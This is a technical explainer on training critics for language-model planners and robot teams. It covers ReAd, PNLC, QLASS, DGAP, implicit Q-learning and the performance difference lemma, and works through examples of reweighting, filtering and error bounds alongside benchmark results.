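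The split depends on the order. If Bob chooses first and waits, the expected return is the average of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35, so his advantage is −0.15. Alice's move to the yellow cube then raises the expected return to 0.5, so her advantage is +0.15. The total is still 0, but each robot's advantage is closer to 0. An advantage measures how much a choice changes the expected return given the choices before it, so it is not a fixed measure of a robot's merit.

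To estimate the intermediate terms, Zhang and colleagues train the critic on groups of robots as well as on the whole team. When the input includes Alice's step but not Bob's, the critic learns from the squared error to predict the average return over what Bob did in the data. In one sample dialogue, Alice was about to move to a yellow cube, and the critic scored Bob waiting at −3.2 and Bob moving to the same cube at +0.6. This wait didn't involve the shortcut's assumption, because Alice was moving.

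### Learning from the value of the next state

Monte Carlo targets give every step in an attempt the credit or blame for the final result. Suppose a robot finds a sponge, drops it behind the stove and fails, so the return for "find a sponge" is 0 in that attempt. In other attempts, robots that started with a sponge in hand usually dried the floor. Temporal-difference learning, which SayCan used for its motor skills, can combine information from all these attempts. It sets the target for "find a sponge" to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of holding a sponge, which is high because the other attempts usually succeeded.

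This reduces the noise from later events, but any error in the value of the next state passes into the target. The method also needs a rule for what happens after that state. Standard Q-learning assumes the best possible next step:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Taking the maximum Q value over possible next steps is risky when the critic learns from a fixed set of records. A language model can write almost any text as its next step, so the step with the highest Q value may never have occurred in the data. The critic's estimate for such a step is a guess, and it goes uncorrected because the planner doesn't try the step during training.

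Implicit Q-learning avoids the maximum. It trains two functions on the stored records and evaluates Q only for steps that occur in them:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[L_2^\tau\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)\right].$$

The second uses an expectile loss, a squared error with different weights for positive and negative differences:

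$$L_2^\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u \geq 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, Q values above and below V count equally, and V is the ordinary average. With $\tau = 0.8$, a Q value above V has four times the weight of one below it, which pulls V towards the better steps. In the spill example, with Q values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, V is 0.35 with $\tau = 0.5$ and about 0.56 with $\tau = 0.8$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, V approaches 0.8, the value of the best recorded step.

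The loss for Q remains an ordinary squared error so that Q averages over chance events after a step, and V then favours the better steps. An expectile loss applied directly to the returns would also favour lucky outcomes, so a reckless step that worked once might look like a good choice.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, used this method to train a critic called PNLC. The critic takes a description of a possible outcome, $g$, as part of its input and estimates the chance of reaching that outcome, rather than predicting a single return. In a task where an agent asks a sceptical person for a charity donation, one outcome might be that the person wants to hear more and another that the person refuses. The critic scores each "thought", a short statement of strategy that the planner writes before its message.

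The data came from deliberately ordinary GPT-3.5 agents on three tasks. It included 2,500 donation dialogues, with an average donation of $0.21, and 2,500 rounds of Avalon, a game of hidden roles, in which the player of interest won 21.4% of the time. The third task was WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each training example, the researchers took a state, a thought and the next state, and used a randomly chosen later state from the same attempt as the outcome. The reward is 1 when the current state matches the outcome and 0 otherwise.

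A language model summarises the history and converts the text to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The critic is a network with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units each. It can be much smaller than a language model because the embedding model has already extracted most of the meaning from the text.

In one example, the critic gave 0.11 to the donor becoming intrigued and 0.58 to the donor remaining unconvinced. These scores look like probabilities, but they also depend on two settings that Hong and colleagues chose. The discount factor of 0.99 lowers the target slightly the longer an outcome takes to reach, and $\tau = 0.8$ shifts it towards the better recorded choices, so the target differs from the frequency with which the data-collecting agent would reach the outcome.

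If the outcomes used for training all come from later in the same attempt, the critic is trained only on outcomes that did occur. To learn that an outcome is unlikely after a certain thought, it would also need examples in which the outcome didn't follow, such as outcomes from other attempts. The paper's description of the training data doesn't mention such examples.

### Labels from a search tree

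Ordinary records rarely show what would have happened if the planner had taken a different step. In a simulator, researchers can find out by returning to an earlier state and trying another step. The attempts then form a tree, with a branch for each alternative.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, built such trees with Monte Carlo tree search. They used WebShop and HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The planner was Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Each round of the search has four stages:

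1. Starting from the task, the search follows the most promising branch to a state that it hasn't expanded yet.
2. The planner proposes five steps from there, and the environment returns the result of each.
3. The planner continues from the new states until the task ends or the attempt reaches its maximum length.
4. The search uses the final reward to update the average at every state along the path. An attempt that runs too long gets a fixed negative reward.

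To decide which branch is promising, the search adds a bonus for states that it has seldom visited:

$$\text{score}(s) = V(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(\text{parent})}{N(s)}}.$$

Here $N$ counts visits and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. After up to 30 rounds, the Q label of a step is the average outcome recorded at the state the step led to. This works because the tasks give reward only at the end and the researchers treat each step's result as predictable.

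Thirty rounds are too few for accurate averages, so Zhai and colleagues use the labels only to form pairs. At each point on the most successful path, they pair the step that the path took with the alternative that has the lowest Q label. They then train a second language model, Phi-1.5 with 1.3 billion parameters, to prefer the first step to the second. The method is a form of direct preference optimisation, in which a step's score depends on how much training has changed its probability:

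$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma\left(Q_\theta(s,a^{\text{win}}) - Q_\theta(s,a^{\text{lose}})\right).$$

In these formulas, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. If training raises the probability of "find a sponge" from 0.02 to 0.06, its score is $0.1 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.11$. If "use the vacuum" falls from 0.05 to 0.01, its score is about −0.16.

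The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. A critic trained this way can rank the candidates in a given state, but its scores are not expected returns, and a score above 0 does not mean that a step is better than the planner's average.

On new pairs, the critic ranked the two steps correctly 83% of the time in WebShop and 67% in HotPotQA, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to their rewards. WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements, while HotPotQA scores each answer 0 or 1. The search also stopped as soon as it found a reward of 1, which left less evidence about the other branches.

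Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, took a different approach to labelling a tree. They first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, to copy expert attempts, and then had it explore from many points in each task. The tasks came from WebShop, a text-based household simulator and a simulator of science experiments. Each label assumes the best continuation that the exploration found:

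$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}\,\text{explored}} Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}), \qquad \gamma = 0.9.$$

QLASS takes the maximum only over steps that the agent tried, unlike standard Q-learning. Suppose the agent explored four next steps after "go to the table", and one dried the floor while the other three led to failure. The average outcome is 0.25, but the QLASS label is 0.9. That label is appropriate if the agent will recognise the good step, perhaps with the critic's help, but it is far too high if the success was luck or the critic can't identify that step.

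Exploration took a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues limited it to the early steps of a task and stopped expanding any new branch that ended with a reward of 0. As a result, a good early step can keep a label of 0 because of one later mistake. To ensure that each tree contained a good path, they also added an expert attempt and explored alternatives to its steps.

Finally, the researchers rescaled the labels so that the lowest in each tree became 0 and the highest became 1. The best result for a task gets a label of 1 even if it earned a reward of only 0.4, so the labels rank the steps within a task but do not show which tasks are going well. They trained the critic, a language model with a small extra network that outputs a number, to predict these labels by minimizing squared error. They also tested different ways of labeling the same trees by using the labels to choose data for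 further training. Their labels gave better results than using average outcomes or copying the final reward to every step.

### A score for resemblance to an expert

A critic-like model can have the same loss and a similar design without being a value function. Qian, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Guided Embodied Planning for LLM Agent*, trained a scorer for a system called DGAP. It is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with an extra layer that outputs a score from 0 to 10, and it learns by squared error. But none of its targets are returns:

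- An expert's action has a target of 10.
- An unrelated action, taken from elsewhere in the demonstrations, has a target of 0.
- For the cases in between, a language model trained to imitate the experts proposes actions. The target is the similarity in meaning between each proposal and the expert's action, multiplied by 10.

When no expert action was available for a new situation, the researchers gave the imitating model's first proposal a score of 10 and compared its other proposals with that one. In these cases, the scorer learns to judge proposals against an imitation of an expert.

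Similar wording can describe actions with opposite effects, such as turning a stove on and turning it off. Like any imitation score, this one can also undervalue a workable step that the expert didn't use, such as "find a towel". A critic trained on returns could learn that a towel works if some recorded attempts used one.

In their theoretical analysis, Qian and colleagues treat the score as a reward and sum it over the task. They say their system instead maximises the score of one step at a time because a scorer for whole episodes would be harder to train. They argue that this is enough for their benchmarks because a successful plan needs the right action at every step. That is plausible for a science experiment with a fixed procedure, but less plausible for a household task with several good solutions.

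DGAP has the advantage of needing only 10 to 30 demonstrations per type of science task and no failed attempts. It improved the plans of strong language models, but its score does not estimate the planner's chance of success.

### Whose behaviour a critic describes

A return includes the results of every later choice, so a critic trained on returns learns how well a step works out for the planner that made those choices. "Find a sponge" would have a lower value for a planner that often fetches an object and then fails to use it. The other training targets make different assumptions about later choices, but they still depend on what the data contain.

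| Critic | Source of the attempts | Later choices that the score assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAd, robot arms | Language model with feedback from physical checks | The average of those attempts |
| ReAd, Overcooked | Human expert | The expert's |
| PNLC | Agents based on GPT-3.5 | Better than the recorded average |
| Step-level Q model | Phi-3-mini with tree search | An average that favours promising branches |
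| QLASS | Llama-2-7B trained on expert attempts, plus one expert attempt per task | The best that the exploration found |

None of these exactly matches the behaviour of the planner that later receives the scores. PNLC's critic learned from GPT-3.5 agents, but its scores went to GPT-4, which probably makes better use of a promising position. Such a critic may still rank the steps correctly, and Zhai and colleagues' critic did help planners other than Phi-3-mini, though less than it helped Phi-3-mini.

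Training a critic on a stronger planner's attempts does not necessarily improve it. Zhang and colleagues compared critics trained on the language model's own attempts, on a human expert's attempts and on an equal mixture of the two, using the hardest sweeping task, and found that expert data brought no improvement. They suggest that mixing two ways of acting made the returns more variable, and that the expert, who nearly always made the best move, visited too few different states. With only ten runs per condition and success rates between 50% and 80%, the differences could be due to chance. The second explanation still describes a real problem, because the critic will have to score mistakes, and an expert's attempts contain little evidence about what happens after one.

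The planner's own attempts can also be narrow, because it tends to reach the same kinds of states. Zhang and colleagues therefore reset the simulator to states the planner would not normally reach and added attempts in which the language model planned from there. The same planner makes the later choices, so the critic still describes the planner's behaviour, but it is trained on a wider range of situations.

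These extra attempts improve coverage of states more than coverage of steps, because the data still contain only the steps the planner chose in each state. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the critic for an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates the two agents still sometimes gave acceptable scores to unreasonable plans. They attribute this to situations outside its training data. That critic had learned from about 2,000 attempts, more than any other in the study.

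## Why should higher-valued steps make a better plan?

A step's Q value rests on the assumption that the base planner μ chooses every later step. A system that uses a critic breaks this assumption because it changes later steps too, so steps with high scores may not add up to a better plan. The performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning shows when they do.

### Adding up the advantages

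Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ from the start of a task. For any new policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The new policy's improvement over the base planner μ equals the total advantage, measured against μ, of the steps it takes in the states it reaches. If these advantages are positive on average, the new policy is better.

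Later papers usually credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and some also cite work by Howard from 1960. The proof is short. On average, an advantage is the reward plus the change in value:

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1})\right] - V^\mu(s_t).$$

In the discounted sum over an attempt, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the total reward minus $V^\mu(s_0)$, which averages to $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$.

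In the spill example, suppose that searching for a sponge and wiping the floor always succeed. The state with the sponge in hand has a value of 0.8, because the base planner usually wipes the floor but sometimes puts the sponge away. Wiping the floor has a Q value of 1, so its advantage is +0.2. If a policy always finds the sponge and then wipes the floor, its two steps have advantages of 0.45 and 0.2, and its success rate is 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1. The Q value of 0.8 for "find a sponge" was too low for this policy, but the advantage of the second step adds the missing 0.2.

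The lemma requires an average over the states that the new policy visits, but there are no records of those states until the policy runs. Researchers often average over the base planner's states instead, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a new policy always finds the sponge but then always puts it away, a step with a Q value of 0.3 and an advantage of −0.5. If the base planner has a sponge in hand in only 30 of 100 attempts, averaging over its states gives an estimated change in success rate of 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.30. The new policy has a sponge in hand every time, so the true change is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and the success rate falls from 0.35 to 0.30.

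*Muesli* (2021), a reinforcement-learning paper, describes the same danger: performance can fall if a policy starts to visit a state more often without having trained in it. The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, so that the states it visits change little. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, for example, moves only part of the way towards a new policy at each update.

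For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states an exact version of the lemma that averages over the old policy's states. But this version uses the new policy's Q values, so it still requires information that the old records don't contain.

Requiring the new policy's average advantage to be at least zero in every state is a stricter condition that avoids the problem. The new policy then cannot do worse than the base planner, whichever states it visits. The reweighting and filtering rules below both meet this condition when the advantages are correct.

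### The best policy close to the base planner

A second reason to stay close to the base planner is the critic's poor coverage of steps that the planner rarely proposes. One way to balance improvement against closeness is to choose, in each state, the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^\mu(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}.$$

The first sum is the average advantage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty on this divergence.

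At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero. With a constant $c$ that keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1, this gives

$$A^\mu(s,a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} + 1\right) - c = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one step's advantage exceeds another's by β, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

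For β = 0.25 in the spill example, the formula multiplies the probability of the vacuum by $e^{-1}$, that of the sponge by $e^{1.8}$ and that of the table by $e^{-0.2}$. The products are about 0.184, 1.815 and 0.164. Dividing each by their sum, 2.163, gives the new probabilities. Other values of β produce a more cautious or a bolder policy:

| β | "use the vacuum" | "find a sponge" | "go to the table" | Expected value |
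|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (base planner) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With β = 0.25, the chance of a dry floor rises from 0.35 to about 0.70, even if the base planner still makes every later choice. The average advantage under this formula is never negative, because the formula maximizes the objective and leaving the planner unchanged would score 0.

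Reweighting steps by their Q values gives the same probabilities as reweighting them by their advantages. Within a state, subtracting V multiplies every weight by the same factor, $\exp(-V/\beta)$, which the normalizer $Z(s)$ cancels, so reweighting doesn't require an estimate of V.

### Rejecting steps instead of reweighting them

The formula requires the probability $\mu(a \mid s)$, which the owner of a closed model may not reveal. Zhang and colleagues replace it in ReAd with a filter that keeps a step only if its advantage is above a threshold $\epsilon \geq 0$:

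$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}\left[A^\mu(s,a) > \epsilon\right]}{Z(s)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A system can apply this rule without knowing any probabilities. It samples a step from the planner, scores it and samples again if the score is too low. With a threshold of 0, only "find a sponge" passes in the spill example, and the expected value rises to 0.80. If every proposal is an independent draw from the base planner, finding a step that passes takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, proposals on average.

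As β approaches 0, the exponential formula puts all the probability on the single best step, while the filter keeps the planner's own proportions among the steps that pass. Zhang and colleagues present the filter as the limit of the formula, which is right only for steps with negative advantage, whose weights vanish.

The filter and a very small β give different results when more than one step is good. Suppose the third option is "find a towel", with a Q value of 0.6, instead of "go to the table". V is 0.41, so both the sponge and the towel pass. The filter chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an expected value of 0.72, while a very small β selects only the sponge, for an expected value of 0.80. The filter is cruder, but it still improves on the base planner's 0.41.

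The cut-off doesn't have to be zero. The average of the values above a cut-off is never lower than the average of all of them, so with true values and fresh draws, filtering doesn't lower the expected value at any cut-off that some step passes. In the original spill example, a cut-off of −0.1 would also admit "go to the table", and the expected value would be 0.60. A baseline error such as the one ReAd makes while soup cooks therefore doesn't by itself turn an improvement into a loss, as long as some step still passes.

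A threshold that is too high can instead rule out every proposal. In the spill task the return cannot exceed 1, so by the lemma the advantages in a plan cannot add up to more than 0.65 on average. An advantage of 0.1 at every step of a ten-step plan would add up to 1, so a system that requires this will reach a state in which no proposal meets the threshold.

### Picking one of several proposals

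Another approach is to sample several steps and have a selector choose one. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, apply the lemma to this arrangement. Their selector is a language-model judge. If $\pi_N$ is the policy that results from choosing among $N$ proposals, it is at least as good as the base planner when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_N},\; a \sim \pi_N}\left[A^\mu(s,a)\right] \geq 0.$$

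Here $d_{\pi_N}$ is the discounted distribution of the states the combined system visits. The selector can choose badly in some states if it chooses well enough in others.

The researchers also split the average advantage into two parts:

$$J(\pi_N) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_N}}\left[g_N(s) - \delta_N(s)\right].$$

The sampling gain $g_N$ is the expected Q value of the best candidate minus V. The selection error $\delta_N$ is the average gap between the best candidate and the one the selector picks.

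In the spill example, a planner that makes four proposals suggests the sponge at least once about 76% of the time. A perfect selector would raise the expected value from 0.35 to 0.67, a sampling gain of 0.32. A selector that picked at random would have a selection error of 0.32, which would cancel the whole gain. A selector can therefore make many mistakes and still help, as long as its choices are better on average than a random candidate.

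The lemma is an equation, so the average advantage is positive exactly when the system beats the base planner. This condition therefore explains an improvement without predicting one. Bhandari and colleagues found higher success rates on terminal tasks, which implies that the average advantage was positive there. To check a judge in advance, someone would have to estimate the advantages of its choices, for example by letting the base planner continue many times from each one.

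### When the critic is wrong

A system has only estimates of these values. Suppose the critic rates "use the vacuum" at 0.6 instead of 0.1, while the baseline stays at 0.35. The vacuum's estimated advantage is then +0.25, so it passes the filter along with the sponge. Because the planner proposes the vacuum more often than the sponge, the vacuum makes up 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the accepted steps. The true expected value of an accepted step is 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.8, or about 0.36, so nearly all of the improvement over the baseline is lost.

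The damage depends on how the system uses the scores. This table gives the true expected value after the choice for three ratings of the vacuum, with the other scores correct:

| Critic's Q for "use the vacuum" | Filter at 0 | Reweighting with β = 0.25 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Taking the highest score works perfectly until the vacuum scores higher than the sponge, and then it fails completely. The filter ignores the ranking of the steps that pass, so the first error hurts it badly and the second, larger one does no further harm. With the first error, reweighting does better than the filter but worse than taking the highest score. With the second, it also does worse than the base planner.

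The result also depends on how the baseline V is computed. If the system averaged the critic's scores, the error would raise V to 0.60 and the vacuum's advantage would be exactly 0, just too low to pass. ReAd takes its joint baseline from the score for waiting, so an error in the vacuum's score would not change the baseline.

The lemma also gives a worst case for a system that always takes the highest score. Suppose that every estimate $\hat{Q}$ is within $e$ of the true $Q^\mu$, and let $\hat{a}$ be the step with the highest estimate. For any other step $a$,

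$$Q^\mu(s,\hat{a}) \;\geq\; \hat{Q}(s,\hat{a}) - e \;\geq\; \hat{Q}(s,a) - e \;\geq\; Q^\mu(s,a) - 2e.$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the base planner's choices gives $Q^\mu(s,\hat{a}) \geq V^\mu(s) - 2e$, so the chosen step has an advantage of at least $-2e$. The lemma adds up these advantages over the whole task:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\geq\; -2e\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots\right) = -\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

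With $e = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss can reach 0.8, because each choice can lose up to 0.04 and the discount weights sum to 20. On a task where success is worth 1 and failure 0, a critic that is never wrong by more than two percentage points could in principle turn a good planner into a poor one.

The errors do this much damage only if they happen to favour the worse step in almost every state and the base planner already chooses the better one. Errors of this size can reverse the ranking of two steps only if their true values differ by 0.04 or less.

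If the system takes the highest-scoring candidate, the bound limits the selection error in the equation for choosing among candidates to at most $2e$. The system is therefore sure to improve when the average sampling gain exceeds $2e$. In the spill example, the gain from four proposals is 0.32, far above the $2e$ of 0.04. The risk is greater during a long stretch of routine steps, where all the proposals are about equally good and choosing among them gains little.

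*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) gives a related bound that compares the result with the best possible policy instead of a base planner. Singh and Yee present it as reassurance that small errors cannot produce arbitrarily bad performance. In one common form, from the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss*, the loss is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the state values, which is 0.76 for the same figures. The notes describe the bound as probably loose, but a limit of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 rules out little, even if the loss rarely reaches it.

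Both bounds depend on the largest error in any relevant state. Critics usually learn by minimising the average squared error on recorded steps, so a critic can have a low average error and still have a large error on a rare step. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes a wider gap between theory and practice, in which the guarantees for mainstream algorithms hold only when the learner can store values more or less state by state, but practical systems use neural networks. The paper proposes new versions of two classic algorithms to restore the guarantees.

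### The proofs behind ReAd and DGAP

Zhang and colleagues state that ReAd's refinement ensures "monotonic improvements" over the language-model planner. They prove that the filtered policy has a positive average advantage in the states that the base planner visits, but then treat this average as the true improvement. The example of the robot putting away the sponge shows that this inference is not valid in general. The proof is easy to repair here because every plan step that passes the filter has a positive advantage, so the total is positive in whatever states the robots reach.

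A second gap is that Zhang and colleagues split the exponential formula for a team into one formula per robot. The split is exact only if a later robot's normalising constant doesn't depend on what the earlier robots chose, but it usually does. In the example of Alice and Bob, with β = 0.25, the probability that Alice goes to the yellow cube is 0.86 under the joint formula and 0.83 under her separate formula. The difference is small, and the filter still improves the plan because each robot's accepted choice adds its own positive advantage.

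The remaining gap, which is harder to close, is that the proof uses the true advantage $A^\mu$ but ReAd filters with the critic's estimate. If the critic's scores for the step and the baseline are each within $e$ of the truth, the estimated advantage can be off by $2e$. A threshold of at least $2e$ would then restore the guarantee. ReAd instead halves its threshold after each rejected proposal, and in the published pseudocode the lower threshold carries over to later steps. This helps the planner find an acceptable step before it runs out of retries, but it also lets through steps whose apparent advantage may be only error.

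ReAd's proof covers only one improvement over the base planner, although "monotonic" also suggests improvement that continues from round to round. The critic's estimates are for the base planner and stay fixed, so a second round would need new estimates for the improved planner, as the shrinking advantage of "find a sponge" showed earlier.

Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for DGAP, whose score measures how closely a step resembles an expert's. They replace the advantage in the exponential formula with the sum of these scores, and conclude that the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the original planner's. The printed objective averages the scores over the original planner's steps, so the average does not depend on the new policy. The formula follows if the average is taken over the new policy's steps instead.

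With that correction, the proof supports a claim about resemblance. In the proof, the return is the undiscounted sum of DGAP's own scores, which run from 0 to 10. This sum can rise while the plan gets worse. If an attempt ends when the task is complete, a perfect ten-step plan totals 100, but a wandering twenty-step plan that scores 6 at each step totals 120.

DGAP checks one step's score at a time and asks for a new step if the score is below 5 in the science tasks or 6 in the household tasks. If each new step is a fresh draw, this would raise the average score of the next step, as any cut-off would, but not necessarily the total score. A step that scores 9 and leads to two steps that score 3 gives a total of 15, while a step that scores 7 and leads to two that score 8 gives a total of 23. The gap between the total and task success is more serious than the gap between a step's score and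 the total, because even a perfectly accurate discriminator would not remove it.

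## How does a planner revise a step that scores badly?

The filter rule draws each new proposal afresh from the base planner, so the planner in the spill example needs about 3.3 proposals on average to reach "find a sponge". A language model can need fewer, because the system can add the rejected step and its score to the next prompt. Suppose the planner never repeats a rejected step but keeps the relative probabilities of the other steps the same. The average then falls to about two proposals, because rejecting "use the vacuum", for example, raises the chance of "find a sponge" from 30% to 60%. A planner that inferred why the vacuum scored badly could propose the sponge next, but one that only reworded the rejected step, as "look for the vacuum in the cupboard", might take longer than fresh draws would.

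### ReAd's loop

ReAd uses the critic's scores twice. They go into the prompt as examples of good and bad steps, and they decide whether the robots carry out a new proposal. For each step, the system runs this loop:

1. The prompt gives the planner the current state, the dialogue from the last round and any steps that the critic has already scored, with their scores. It asks for the step with the highest advantage.
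2. The planner proposes a step and explains it to the other robots.
3. The critic estimates the step's advantage.
4. If the score is too low, the system adds the step and its score to the prompt and asks for another. It allows up to 15 rounds of this, or 10 in the cube-sorting task.
5. Once a step passes, a motion planner turns it into movement.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from the sweeping task. Alice, the robot with the dustpan, has collected two green cubes and proposes moving to the trash bin to empty the dustpan. In this simulator the "move" command works only for cubes, so the step would do nothing, and the critic gives it an advantage of −0.67. The system sends the proposal back to Alice with its score, a note that she may have misunderstood the state of the environment, and a request for an action that scores above 0. Alice then proposes emptying the dustpan straight away,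 which scores 17.4.

The warning about a misunderstanding is a standard sentence that accompanies low scores, so the planner has to find the mistake itself. In another exchange, Alice next proposes approaching the nearest cube, a pink one, when the task calls for yellow and green cubes. The proposal scores −0.09 and gets the same warning, even though the move is useless rather than illegal. A planner can cope with such vague feedback when there are few alternatives. Alice, for example, can only move to a cube, empty the dustpan or wait.

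ReAd keeps lowering the threshold that a step's estimated advantage must exceed. When two robots plan in turn, the threshold halves every timestep even if the critic rejects nothing, so the check soon becomes little more than a test of whether the estimated advantage is positive.

### One robot at a time, or all together

Zhang and colleagues built two versions of the loop. In ReAd-S, the planner chooses an action for one robot at a time and gets a score for each. In ReAd-J, it proposes a joint step for the whole team and gets a single score.

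The researchers tested both with GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, on 14 harder variants of tasks from RoCoBench, a benchmark for robot arms that work together. They ran each task ten times. The comparison systems got feedback from the environment instead of a critic:

- RoCo has the robots discuss a plan in turn and checks it against the physical environment.
- ReAct writes out its reasoning before each action.
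- Reflexion adds written reflections on what went wrong.
- MindAgent and Central Plan each use one planner for the whole team.

Most systems did well on the easy variants. The differences appeared on the hardest ones, such as sweeping up six of nine cubes or stacking a nine-item sandwich:

| System | Sweeping: successes in 10 runs | Sweeping: model queries per run | Sandwich: successes in 10 runs | Sandwich: model queries per run |
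|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAd-S (in turn) | 8 | 31.4 | 10 | 27.9 |
| RoCo (in turn) | 6 | 41.8 | 5 | 43.1 |
| ReAd-J (jointly) | 8 | 16.4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| ReAct (jointly) | 4 | 15.2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| Reflexion (jointly) | 3 | 15.1 | 5 | 17.7 |
| MindAgent (jointly) | 2 | 15.1 | 6 | 16.5 |
| Central Plan (jointly) | 0 | 15.0 | 4 | 80.5 |

ReAd-J succeeded as often as ReAd-S with about half the queries or fewer, so scoring each robot separately brought no visible benefit in these tasks. The comparison isn't quite even, because ReAd-J gave its planner the whole state while ReAd-S gave each robot only a partial view. Separate scores might also matter more in teams larger than the two or three robots tested here, since more robots' actions could be responsible for a bad joint score.

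The critic also made the plans shorter. One sorting task takes at least three steps, and ReAd-S completed it in 3.7 on average, compared with 6.4 for RoCo. In an example from a sweeping task, RoCo's planner had the robots get the last cube into the dustpan, then treated the job as finished and had them wait for two rounds instead of emptying the dustpan. A critic trained on returns should give that wait a low score because the reward is still to come.

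Across the robot-arm tasks, ReAd-J used 13 million tokens including data collection, and the other joint planners used 11 to 15 million. ReAd-S used 16 million and RoCo 24 million. ReAd-J therefore starts to save tokens only if people keep using the critic after the experiment.

Overcooked, the cooking game, was much harder for all the systems. ReAd-J delivered the soup in 4 of 10 runs in a cramped kitchen and in 3 of 10 in a kitchen that separates the agents. ReAct, Reflexion, MindAgent and Central Plan never delivered it in either. The limit of 25 steps left little room for error in the second kitchen, where delivering the soup takes at least 22. ReAd-J's critic had also learned from a human expert's attempts, which the other systems didn't have. The result shows that a planner can gain some of an expert's knowledge through scores, but not that scores are better feedback than environment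 messages with equally good information.

### Resetting the task without warning

A planner that relies on its own history can go wrong if the world changes without its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested this by returning a seven-item sandwich task to its starting position partway through, without mentioning it in the prompt or deleting the old dialogue. RoCo normally keeps the whole dialogue, so they added one version that kept only the last round, as ReAd does, and another that was told about the reset. These are the successes in ten runs:

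| Reset at step | ReAd-S | RoCo | RoCo, last round only | RoCo, told of the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

ReAd's critic takes the simulator's current variables as input, not the dialogue. If the planner proposes adding an ingredient to a stack that no longer exists, the critic can give the step a low score even though it looks right from the dialogue. The planner needed many corrections after a reset at step 3, with ReAd-S using 49 queries per run, compared with 22 without a reset.

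Part of the gap between ReAd-S and RoCo comes from speed rather than ability to recover. Each run had a limit of 15 steps, and the reset at step 3 wasted three of them. RoCo took 11.5 steps on average without a reset, so it would have needed about 14.5 even if it had noticed the reset immediately. ReAd-S took 8.9, which left it several steps to recover. This would help explain why RoCo failed half its runs even when it knew about the reset. A longer limit would have tested recovery more directly.

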